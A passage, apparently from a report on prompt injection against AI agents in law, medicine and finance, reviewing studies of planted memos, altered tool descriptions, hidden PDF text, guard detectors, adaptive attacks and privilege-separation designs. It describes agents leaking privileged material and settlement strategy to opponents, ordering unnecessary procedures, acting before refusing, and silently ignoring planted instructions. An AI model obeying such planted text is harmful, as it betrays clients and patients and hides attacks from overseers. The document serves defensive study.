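All eight combinations did worse in legal work than overall. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 9.7% of the ordinary legal tasks and often missed the planted text because it could not take in enough material, so its fairly low figure for legal work is not a reason to choose it.

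Chen and colleagues attribute the legal results to trust. An agent working for a law firm expects to find instructions in the firm's records, such as a partner's note on a matter or a memo to an associate. Their attacker exploited this by planting fake notes and memos from a partner. When the attacker could plant text only in the material the agent read, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 64% of legal tasks but only 18% of finance tasks, where the text was in web pages that the agent had less reason to obey. One would expect something similar from Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's authority largely by how it sounds.

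Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut its overall rate by about a quarter but barely changed its legal rate.

The medical figures need careful interpretation because much of what the attacks attempted had nothing to do with secrecy. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, a patient has haemorrhoids, and a planted hospital policy requires an expensive scan or procedure for every diagnosis. GPT-5.4 made the correct diagnosis but also ordered an unnecessary colonoscopy and pelvic MRI. A clinic can infer from this that such an agent is easy to mislead, but not how readily it would send out a patient's record.

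### Leaks of legal secrets

The results for legal work are detailed enough to separate out the attacks on confidentiality. The 200 indirect legal tasks fall into 12 categories, and four of these, with 17 tasks each, cover such attacks: redirecting confidential correspondence to an outsider, sending out client information disguised as routine correspondence, leaking litigation strategy, and putting legally privileged material into a court filing.

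In the filing tasks, GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework included the privileged material 70.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 in the same framework did so 47.1% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so 29.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Chen and colleagues added for the legal tests, never included it. Across all four categories, GPT-5.2 gave away a secret in 40 of 68 tasks, while Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, did so in one.

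Privileged material in a draft filing can get out even if the agent has no email, because the lawyer sends the filing. A confidential settlement can get out the same way when a lawyer mistakes it for a public example.

One of the strategy tasks closely resembles the defence firm's situation. An agent running GPT-5.4 works as an associate in a patent case. The partners ask it to review the documents, research damages awards and write a privileged memo with a settlement range. The attacker has planted a false document in the firm's files and altered the descriptions of two of the agent's tools. The agent emails the strategy, including the client's position on settlement, to the opposing lawyer.

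An opponent who can only hand over documents could not have carried out all of these attacks. Two-thirds of the legal attacks relied at least partly on altered tool descriptions, which would require breaking into the firm's software or its supplier's. The rest planted text in the firm's own matter notes, document store or legal research results, as an insider or intruder might. None of the attacks came in documents produced by an opponent.

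How far the legal figures apply to document 4,117 therefore depends on where the firm keeps it. If the production sits in a separate folder and the agent is told that the opponent wrote everything in it, the agent has less reason to treat a paragraph as a partner's order. DTap's results across all domains support this. GPT-5.4 followed 83.3% of the instructions planted in skills and 22.2% of those planted in the agent's surroundings, such as emails, documents and web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 19.7% of those planted in its surroundings. Around one in five is probably a better estimate for an opponent's document than the two in three that GPT-5.2 scored in legal work. But many firms load productions into the same system that holds their own memos. The attacker's most common method in the legal tests was to put a forged memo in that system, where an agent has little evidence of who wrote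 it.

### What the differences between models mean

A firm's choice of model matters a lot, though it isn't enough on its own. Opus 4.6 resisted 119 of the 132 legal attacks that worked on GPT-5.2. It was also no less useful, completing 94.0% of the ordinary legal work against GPT-5.2's 90.9% when both ran in OpenClaw.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.2 because the attacker refined its instructions against GPT-5.1, an earlier model from the same company, and models from one company probably share weaknesses. An attacker who practised on Opus 4.6 would presumably do better than 9.5%. Opus 4.6 was good at ignoring obviously harmful instructions but much less reliable when the harmful step looked like ordinary office procedure. Chen and colleagues describe the kind of instruction that can get past it, such as a note in the matter file that looks like a routine request to copy someone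 in on a draft but gives the opposing lawyer's address.

The sample is also small. Opus 4.6 kept privileged material out of all 17 filings, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. The same model leaked strategy in two of 17 tasks in OpenClaw, but in none in Claude Code.

When Opus 4.6 resisted a planted instruction, it usually didn't tell the user. In 77% of the indirect legal tests, it finished the user's task and ignored the instruction, with no comment or refusal. This is far better for the client than a leak, but the lawyer never learns that somebody planted an instruction. The opponent can try again, and the firm has no reason to look more closely at the remaining documents.

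An agent can also refuse too late. In the legal tests where the user was the attacker, GPT-5.2 stopped short of the full goal 81 times in OpenAI's framework, but in 22.2% of those cases it had already done some of the damage, such as sending an email or saving a filing. Chen and colleagues saw none of this in OpenClaw, which they say makes an agent commit to a whole plan before taking any action. The timing matters for client confidences because nobody can take back an email to the other side.

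Attackers can also split an instruction across several messages. In one of DTap's payment tasks, an email asks the agent to update an emergency contact, a chat message asks it to transfer a deposit to the emergency contact, and a calendar note asks it to work through the to-do list. A person who checked any one of these messages would find nothing wrong with it, but an agent that follows all three sends the user's money to the attacker. A bank's agent that reads many short messages from customers would be an obvious target.

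Newer models seem to resist better. In OpenClaw, the legal rate was 40.7% with GPT-5.5, down from 65.0% with GPT-5.2. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, so DTap's figures probably overstate the risk from the best agents on sale in December 2026. But 40.7% is still far from safe, and some firms will keep using older or cheaper models that their software vendor chose.

### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

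An attacker can try more than once. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model it has since replaced, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, and no attempt's result depended on another's, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

This gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Anthropic's figure is slightly lower for ten attempts but much lower for a hundred.

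The most likely explanation is that the model's vulnerability varies with the task, the tools and what the attacker wants. It may resist every planted instruction in some situations and be fairly easy to fool in others. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that no attempt ever succeeds in 37% of situations, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average. Ten attempts succeed 34% of the time and a hundred succeed 63% of the time, almost exactly as Anthropic reported.

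Real situations surely vary more gradually, and other mixtures would fit the three figures as well. But this kind of variation always makes the success rate lower than the formula gives, because extra attempts don't help in situations where the attack never works. With a gradual mixture, the success rate would keep rising slowly beyond a hundred attempts instead of staying at 63%, as it does in the simple model.

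Only documents with planted instructions count as attempts in the formula, not all 10,000 documents that the defence firm's agent reads. If the opponent has planted an instruction in one document, and the agent reads it once, the Opus 4.5 figures suggest a 4.7% chance that the agent obeys. With almost no extra effort, the opponent could plant different instructions in 100 documents, 1% of the production, which would raise the chance to about 63%.

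Even the 63% is an average over many situations, and the defence firm is in only one, because its agent has the same tools and task throughout the production. In the simple model, that agent would either ignore all 100 instructions or have a more than 99% chance of obeying at least one. The firm can't tell from the published average which is true of its agent.

The real odds could be worse for two reasons. The firm may have the agent reread the production each time a new question comes up, and every reading gives a planted instruction another chance to work. The opponent can also practise, since anyone can subscribe to a commercial model, build a mock client file, and try out instructions until one works reliably. If the opponent then plants only that one, the 4.7% figure, which includes all the failures, no longer describes the risk. Chen and colleagues' attacker practised on GPT-5.1 in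 much the same way, and GPT-5.2 then obeyed about two-thirds of the resulting attacks in legal work.

However, an opponent who plants more instructions is easier to catch. Elliott hid text in filing after filing, and it did not help him. If 100 documents contain hidden paragraphs, the firm has 100 chances to find one. An opponent who can practise beforehand has less need to take that risk, so a single well-rehearsed document is more worrying than many unrehearsed ones.

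If a firm relied on the model alone to resist planted instructions, its agent could obey no more than about one in 10,000 to keep the chance of obeying any of 100 independent attempts below 1%. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take roughly 30,000 attacks with no successes. DTap, which took a team of 17 specialists 20 months to build, has 1,998 indirect attacks, and every agent in its main results obeyed at least a sixth of them.

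## Can planted instructions be found before the agent reads them?

Since no model ignores every planted instruction, a firm may want to catch them before its agent reads the document. It can compare each page as a person sees it with the text stored in the file, or let the agent read only an image of the page. It can also run a guard, a classifier or model that screens text for prompt injection. The first two methods deal with most hidden text, but an instruction printed in ordinary black type and worded like a contract clause gets past both. Most guards also miss this kind of instruction, although a large language model used as a guard does much better.

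### Comparing the page with its text

A PDF file stores what to draw on the page separately from the characters the drawing stands for, so the two can disagree. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for such disagreements. The tool searches the extracted text for passages resembling any of ten suspicious phrases. It then makes an image of the spot where each passage should appear and reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. If the words are missing from the image, the tool raises an alarm.

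Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference. It flagged three, all harmless, so its false positive rate (the share of harmless documents flagged) was about 0.09%. It also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents Murray had collected. He found most of those documents by searching the web for stock phrases much like the ones on the tool's list, which makes the perfect score less impressive than it looks. Most of the listed phrases concern paper reviews and job applications, so a paragraph in white text asking for a settlement memo might match none of them.

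A firm could drop the phrase list and flag all invisible text, but it would get many false alarms. Wermelinger (2025) points out in *Invisible Ink* that invisible content is very common in legitimate PDFs. For example, scanning software often stores the recognised words invisibly behind the page image so that people can search it. Comparing the invisible words with the visible ones works better on such files because the two should match, though recognition errors will still cause some mismatches.

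The comparison also has to use the same extraction software as the agent. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) catalogued 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. Some involve no hidden text. For example, a font can draw the letter R where the file records an A, so a person and a model read different words in the same place. Adobe Acrobat extracted the wrong text in 9 of the 25 cases, and PDFium, an open-source library, did so in 22. A firm that checks documents with Acrobat but feeds its agent through PDFium could approve a document without checking the text its agent will read.

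All seven commercial AI services that Liu and Ming tested were vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25 methods, and the worst to 21. The planted text contained false statements instead of instructions, so the results show what reaches a model but not whether it would obey planted instructions.

A detector that checks only a document's extracted text misses evidence that an instruction was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested Meta's PromptGuard on the extracted text of PDFs with hidden instructions, and it caught 25% of them. A detector that also examined the file's structure caught 971 of 973, while wrongly flagging 78 of 1,946 harmless files. However, the test files were one-page documents from a single generator, and this second detector did badly on some hiding methods absent from its training data. When the instruction was spelled out in initial letters, the detector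 rated the tampered copy as more suspicious than the harmless version only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Reading only the image of the page

Giving the agent only the text that OCR finds in a picture of the page can remove hidden text without anyone having to detect it, though some may get through. In *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, Thomson Reuters says its legal assistant CoCounsel passes imported Word and PDF documents through OCR, which captures only text that people can see. But Murray found that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, could read off-white letters on a white background that no person would notice. He had to blur low-contrast areas to stop it.

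The two accounts are compatible because they concern different ways of hiding text:

| How the instruction appears | Comparing page and text | Reading only the page image |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly white on white, off the page, or under a picture | Finds it | Removes it |
| Extremely small type | Usually finds it | Usually removes it |
| Off-white on white | May miss it | May pass it to the agent |
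| Stored characters that differ from the letters drawn | Finds it, if the extraction software matches the agent's | Removes it |
| Ordinary visible print | Misses it | Passes it to the agent |

Thomson Reuters is therefore right about the white text in the Connecticut filing, but its general claim is too strong. Any such claim also depends on the product using OCR every time. Liu and Ming found one web service that ignored stored text in short PDFs but read it in longer ones, apparently because it switched to text extraction. A firm can test its own tool by putting a harmless sentence in white text in a long document and asking the tool about that sentence.

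Clinics have another reason to be careful, because the image itself may come from outside the clinic. *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can be manipulated if it trusts the text it reads in medical images. Its experiments on brain scans included text that people cannot see.

Another drawback of reading only the image is that the firm never finds out that an opponent planted something. The Brazilian court's tool avoided this by flagging the hidden text as well as withholding it. A firm can do the same by running the comparison first, then giving its agent only the text from the image.

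Neither method helps if the opponent prints the paragraph in document 4,117 in black, as clause 14 of the maintenance contract. The page and the stored text then match, and OCR reads the clause correctly, so the planted instruction can be found only by judging its wording.

### Eleven guards on real contracts

Contracts are hard for guards to screen because they consist largely of commands, such as those setting out what the supplier shall deliver and when the customer shall pay. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, published the first false positive rates for guards on legal contracts. All three work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company. They tested eleven guards that anyone can download on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator.

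These guards are small classifiers that read a few hundred words at a time. Heimann and colleagues therefore split each contract into pieces and counted it as flagged if any piece scored above the guard's default threshold. A firm would have to do the same, and each additional piece adds another chance of a false alarm. A typical contract had 13 pieces. If each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 12% of harmless contracts of that length would be flagged.

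To measure how well attacks could be detected, they inserted them into 60 contracts from each collection and compared each altered contract with its original. Nine of the attacks direct an AI reviewer to a particular conclusion, for example that a contract contains no service-level commitments (promises about matters such as uptime). Four of these nine read like familiar prompt injections, and the other five read like contract language or a lawyer's notes.

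The last column of the table below shows how reliably each detector scored an altered private contract above its original. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | False positives, private | False positives, public | Separation, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 0.828 |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 |
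| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 |
| Prompt Guard 1-86M | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 |
| Prompt Guard 2-86M | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 |
| Prompt Guard 2-22M | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 |
| Five search patterns | 0.29% | 0.00% | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 |
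| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.000 |

The guards that raised the fewest false alarms mostly did so because they flagged almost nothing. Horizon Labs trained its guard on attacks carried by documents, and it was the best of the eleven at telling altered contracts from unaltered ones. But its score also rose when Heimann and colleagues inserted something harmless, so it had largely learned to detect edits rather than attacks.

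The five search patterns are a deliberately crude baseline. Heimann and colleagues wrote them before examining any contracts, to find stock phrases such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The patterns caught two of the nine attacks (22.2%) and mistakenly flagged two of the 683 private contracts. No guard did better on both measures. Even with its threshold reset to allow false alarms on 1% of contracts, the best guard caught only 31.5% of the attacks in public contracts and 38.0% in private ones.

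The guards seem to respond more to an instruction's style than to the action it calls for. Seven of the eleven gave an instruction a lower score when it addressed an AI system by name, although that ought to be a warning sign in a contract. Surrounding text also made attacks harder to detect. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four familiar-style attacks on their own, but when they were inserted into contracts it had not flagged, it flagged only 2% of those contracts. PIGuard detected just one of the five attacks written in contract language on its own, and caught that one in 5% of contracts.

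Three further attacks contain no instruction. They make claims about the scope of the review, such as that lawyers on both sides have already approved the service-level provisions, or that a separate letter deals with them. No guard detected these attacks. A guard trained to recognise commands has no command to find in such a claim. An honest lawyer might write the same words, and whether they are true depends on facts outside the document.

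### Using a language model as the guard

Heimann and colleagues also asked two of Anthropic's models, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, whether each piece of a contract contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Opus separated every altered contract from its original in both collections and raised no false alarms. Haiku did almost as well at detection, but more than 80% of the time it flagged a harmless request that AI reviewers include the contract's date in their summaries. Both models caught some of the claims about scope, and Haiku caught more than Opus.

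Haiku and Opus work well together when Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. On the private contracts, this two-stage arrangement caught 90.0% of the nine attacks, raised no false alarms and no longer flagged the harmless request. It was also 6.5 times cheaper than using Opus throughout. Ignoring Haiku's less confident alarms instead was slightly cheaper still, but caught 84.4% of the attacks and flagged the harmless request 65% of the time. Because Opus can dismiss Haiku's flags, the two-stage arrangement presumably misses some scope claims that Haiku alone would catch.

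The Claude false positive rates are less certain than they look in the table. Heimann and colleagues say the rates cover every contract, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 gives 1.67%, and none out of 510 gives 5.00%. Those rates match one and three out of 60, so the Claude rates probably come from 60 contracts in each collection. Even with no false alarms in 60 contracts, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

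Suppose a firm screens 1,000 contracts, and five of them contain a planted instruction written in contract language. PIGuard would wrongly flag about 86 of the 995 harmless contracts (8.64%). If it catches 5% of real attacks, it has a 77% chance of missing all five. The 5% is a high estimate, because it covers only the one attack in five that PIGuard recognised at all, and the overall rate may be nearer 1%. PIGuard also has about a one-in-three chance of flagging at least one of the five contracts because of some other passage, which would send the lawyer to the wrong clause. At ten minutes per alarm, the firm would spend about 14 hours checking false alarms and probably find none of the planted instructions.

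With the two-stage arrangement, the firm could expect to catch at least four of the five attacks. The 90% detection rate includes easier attacks in a familiar style, but even if every missed attack used contract language, the rate for attacks of that kind would be 82%. The firm might see no false alarms, or as many as 50 if the true rate is near the top of the plausible range, and a lawyer could reasonably check them all.

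These attacks steer a review instead of stealing data, so the rates may not apply to the defence firm's problem. An instruction to send out a memo needs an action and a destination, which might make it easier to detect. But contracts routinely say where to send notices and copies, and an opponent could word the instruction to look like one of those clauses. Heimann and colleagues also did not adapt the wording of their attacks in response to the detector.

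### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried such attacks on twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules. Most had previously reported attack success rates near zero. In the most common method, a program generates wordings, tests them against the defence and revises the best ones. The attacks broke all twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

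Four of the twelve defences were guards. The attacks succeeded in over 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. These percentages are the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually found a wording that worked, not the chance that a single planted document succeeds. Against two defences that try to keep the model focused on the user's request, the success rate rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with these attacks. Adding more guards did not solve the problem. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people also beat every defence they faced.

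The attacking program saw the guard's score after each attempt, which an opponent in a lawsuit could not do. But an opponent who guesses which guard the firm uses can often download it and practise against it. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office procedure. Nasr and colleagues argue that a guard could not flag such text without raising many more false alarms. That would be a serious problem in a law firm, where most documents are routine office procedure.

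Since then, models have become harder to fool and attackers more capable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 AI agents shared notes while attacking one model, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10, and three models with downloadable weights in one each. Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario when weaker Gemini models attacked it, but that fell to 87 when Argon attacked itself.

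Kurakin and colleagues switched off all defences outside the model for these tests, so the figures don't show how well those defences work. The attacks also tried to trigger harmless but irrelevant actions, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to send out a client's memo. In a smaller test with Google's additional defences switched on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 attempts.

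A language model used as a guard also has to read the opponent's text, and Narisetty and colleagues note that it can fall for an injection itself. Heimann and colleagues did not test their two-stage arrangement against an adaptive attacker, so its 90% result is best read as applying only to opponents who have not practised on it.

Checking an agent's output may be more dependable than screening the documents it reads. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked the model's answers before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code can catch a password more easily than a settlement ceiling, which an agent could write in words, as a range, or in two halves.

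### What screening is still good for

Nasr and colleagues still consider guards worth having against unsophisticated attacks, the kind litigants have used so far. Comparing how a page looks with its underlying text can reveal white text like that in the Connecticut and Pará filings. A firm that finds such text can stop the agent, search the rest of the production and take the document to the judge.

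A check that catches only 5% of planted instructions has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 100, if its results are independent. That catch helps little if nobody notices it among the false alarms. Across the defence firm's 10,000 documents, PIGuard would raise more than 800 false alarms at its rate for private contracts, while Murray's tool would raise about nine at its rate for research papers.

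Screening could still miss a single clause in visible print that an attacker has carefully tested beforehand, so a firm should not give its agent more access just because a production has passed screening. If screening misses the clause in document 4,117, the settlement memo is safe only if the model ignores the clause or a control outside the model stops the agent from opening the memo or sending it out.

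## Can separating an agent's access rights keep confidences in?

A law firm can build its agent so that a planted instruction cannot get the settlement memo to the opponent, even if the instruction fools the model. In this method, called privilege separation, the part of the system that reads untrusted text cannot reach secrets or act, and ordinary program code decides what the system may send out. Such designs have stopped nearly all the attacks researchers have tried on them. However, agents usually complete fewer tasks this way, and the strictest version would hold back almost every legitimate letter to an opponent until a person approved it.

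### Two models with a program between them

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller stores the quarantined model's output under a name, and the privileged model sees only that name.

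Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of document 4,117. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the document, and the controller stores the text as DOC1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of DOC1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as SUMMARY1, and shows it to the lawyer when the privileged model sends the command to do so. If clause 14 contains an instruction to email the settlement memo, the only model that reads the instruction cannot send email or open the memo.

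Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may pass back a choice from a fixed list, such as whether a document is a contract or a letter, because the controller can confirm that the answer is on the list.

Willison called his own design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted input, so a lawyer who pastes a paragraph of the opponent's letter into a request passes that paragraph directly to the privileged model.

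Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind described a gap that attackers can exploit even if the user makes no mistake. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and some meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

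### Tracking where each value came from

DeepMind built a system called CaMeL to address this. Its planner also sees only the user's request, but it writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model without tools still reads the untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. It also records which earlier values each new value came from. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Bob's address came from notes that other people can edit, so the interpreter asks the user before sending anything there, unless the address is already on a trusted list.

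Willison points out that this separation can also keep the client's file from the commercial AI provider. The planner needs a powerful model, which for most firms means a commercial one, but it never receives the documents. A smaller model on the firm's own computers could read them. The provider would then receive only the lawyers' requests, though these may be confidential too.

Writing the plan first is a disadvantage when the right steps depend on what a document contains. Although an agent can plan in advance how to summarise 10,000 documents, it cannot plan how to deal with a letter it has not read, because the letter might need a reply, a diary entry or no action.

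FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft, lets the planner read a document but restricts what it can do afterwards. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain that FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text from the planner in named variables, much as Willison's controller does. The planner can open a variable if it needs to, but the code then treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and refuses actions such as payments.

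The planner can also ask an isolated model a question that must be answered in a fixed form. For example, it can ask whether a letter proposes a meeting and accept only yes or no. The letter's author may be able to make the answer wrong, but cannot fit an instruction into it.

### Who may read a text made from several sources

Trust labels limit what an opponent's text can make an agent do. To protect the settlement ceiling, the code also has to know who may see it. FIDES can give each piece of data a list of permitted readers. A text made from several sources then gets only the readers that all the lists have in common:

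readers(new text) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "people on both lists". The code lets a message go only if every recipient is on the resulting list. For the defence firm, the lists might look like this:

| Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Document 4,117 | Litigation team, client, opponent |
| Settlement memo | Litigation team, client |
| Comparison of document 4,117 with the memo | Litigation team, client |
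| Bidder's price, from another matter | Deal team, bidder |
| Summary using both the memo and the bidder's price | Only people on both teams |

Suppose clause 14 fools the model, and the agent writes an email to the opponent after reading the memo. The email gets the memo's list of permitted readers, and the code blocks it because the opponent is not on that list. The code does not need to find the figure in the text, so disguising the figure would not help.

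The same rule keeps matters apart, whether or not anyone is attacking. If an agent copies a clause from the bidder's contract into a draft for the litigation team, only people who may see both files can receive the draft. If the firm keeps the two teams separate, no one can receive it. If one partner works on both matters, that partner can receive it, but the clients and the junior lawyers who work on only one of the matters cannot.

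Law firms can apply this rule more easily than most organisations because they already keep a list of permitted readers for each matter. But they need a stricter version than researchers usually test. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an agent send data out if the recipients are allowed to read all of it or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send. The second condition assumes that users intend to send what they ask the agent to send. That is reasonable in an ordinary office, where the attacker is a stranger whose address the user never typed.

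In a lawsuit, the attacker may be the person the lawyer is writing to. Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to use the client's file to answer the opponent's latest letter and to send the reply. The request is genuine and the address is correct. An isolated model reads the letter and the memo together to write the reply, and a sentence planted in the letter gets it to include the ceiling. If the code checks only who decided to send the reply and where it is going, the opponent receives the $2.4 million figure. The code also has to check who is allowed to read each source, even when the lawyer asked for the reply.

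### Letters that have to go out

The strict rule also blocks legitimate letters. Suppose the client authorises an offer of $1.8 million. The offer comes from the client's instructions, which the opponent may not read, so the code stops the letter. The code cannot distinguish a letter that contains only the offer from one that also reveals the ceiling, because it tracks where information came from, not what the letter says. Almost everything a litigator writes to an opponent draws on client confidences.

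Security researchers call the deliberate release of secret data declassification, and most designs leave it to a person. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask the user to lift the secrecy of a piece of data altogether, but decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. A person has to approve each message instead. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that declassification is hard to combine with a good user experience, and Willison worries that users who see too many requests will approve everything.

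The burden depends on whom the professional writes to. A clinic can send a patient her own test result, or a bank can tell a customer his balance, without approval, because the recipient is already on the list of readers. The defence firm's letters to the opponent nearly always need approval, but the firm sends far fewer letters than it reads documents, and a lawyer would normally read each letter before it went out anyway.

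The lawyer still has to notice the problem, and a hint about the ceiling in the middle of a two-page letter is easy to miss. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the approver where the data came from, though they leave the design of such a screen to future work. Seeing the source could help the defence firm a good deal. If the lawyer sees that a letter about a site inspection date draws on the settlement memo, they have reason to reread the letter.

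The text also must not change after the lawyer approves it. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a system that ties each permission to one exact action. If the message, the people whose text influenced it, or the access policy changes before sending, the code blocks the message.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, try to reduce the number of approvals with a system called FlowSeal. A summary of two protected records needs permission for both. When an agent tries to send something to an unfamiliar recipient, FlowSeal passes the draft and the relevant records to a separate model, whose only output is whether the draft is safe. If it is not, the owner of the records can consent to the disclosure. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best defence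 that relied on instructions to the model.

With FlowSeal, the defence firm would not have to approve a letter that only confirms a meeting. However, Shim and colleagues did not design it to withstand prompt injection, and an opponent's wording could reach the checking model through the draft. FlowSeal should also block the $1.8 million offer, since that comes from a protected record. The lawyer would then have to consent to releasing the whole record, and if that record is the memo, the release would include the ceiling. It would be safer to put the approved offer in its own record, give the opponent read access to only that record, and have the agent write the letter without opening the memo.

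Costa and colleagues also suggest relaxing the check for very short answers to let some information through. A single yes or no reveals little, but several can add up. If the ceiling could be any multiple of $100,000 up to $10 million, there are 100 possibilities. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^7, or 128, possibilities, which is enough to identify the figure. A firm that allowed such answers would need to limit how many an outsider could obtain.

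### Designs that do without labels

Tracking the source and readers of every value usually means rebuilding the agent. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent because it only checks each tool call against a list of rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to post a summary to a user called Alice on Slack. One rule lets the agent send Slack messages, but only to Alice. No rule lets it send email, so if a planted instruction makes it try to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call.

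A language model writes Progent's first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection might fool this model too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could get Progent to relax its own restrictions. To guard against this, Shi and colleagues use a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether a proposed change would permit anything new. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect at once, and the rest, 6% in their tests, need approval. A firm can set Progent to approve every change automatically, but that would remove this protection.

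Progent checks where a message is going but does not track where its contents came from. The Slack rule in Shi and colleagues' example fixes the recipient but allows any content. A similar rule for letters to the opponent would allow a letter that disclosed the settlement ceiling.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) restricts the text that passes between two agents. An Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but cannot act. A Safe Agent acts, but sees only trusted material and short hints from the Explore Agent, of at most 100 or 200 characters depending on the test. Short hints can be enough because the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and needs to supply only what is missing for the next step.

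The security of this design depends on Hu and colleagues' finding that long injections, which do not fit into a hint, are usually the only ones that work against the strongest current models. A detector also screens each hint. Together, these measures may well keep an opponent's instructions away from the agent that can act, but the design does not check what that agent sends out, and the settlement ceiling takes up far fewer than 100 characters.

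The designs therefore give the defence firm different protection against two kinds of leak:

| Design | Memo emailed to a stranger | Ceiling added to a letter the lawyer asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Two models (2023) | Blocked, unless the address comes from an untrusted document | Not blocked |
| CaMeL | Blocked | Blocked if the policy checks who may read every source |
| FIDES | Blocked | Blocked under the strict rule |
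| Progent | Blocked, unless a rule permits the address | Not blocked |
| Twin Agent | Usually prevented | Not checked |

### What the tests found

Most of the published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attackers' instructions hidden in some of the data. The tests differ in their models and settings, so each row below is best read on its own.

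| Defence and test | Tasks completed, without → with defence | Attack success, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, OpenAI's o3 | 84% → 77% | None succeeded with the defence |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 84% → 50% | 152 attacks → none |
| Progent, its developers' test | Little change | 39.9% → 1.0% |
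| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% → 27.1% | 25.8% → 4.2% |

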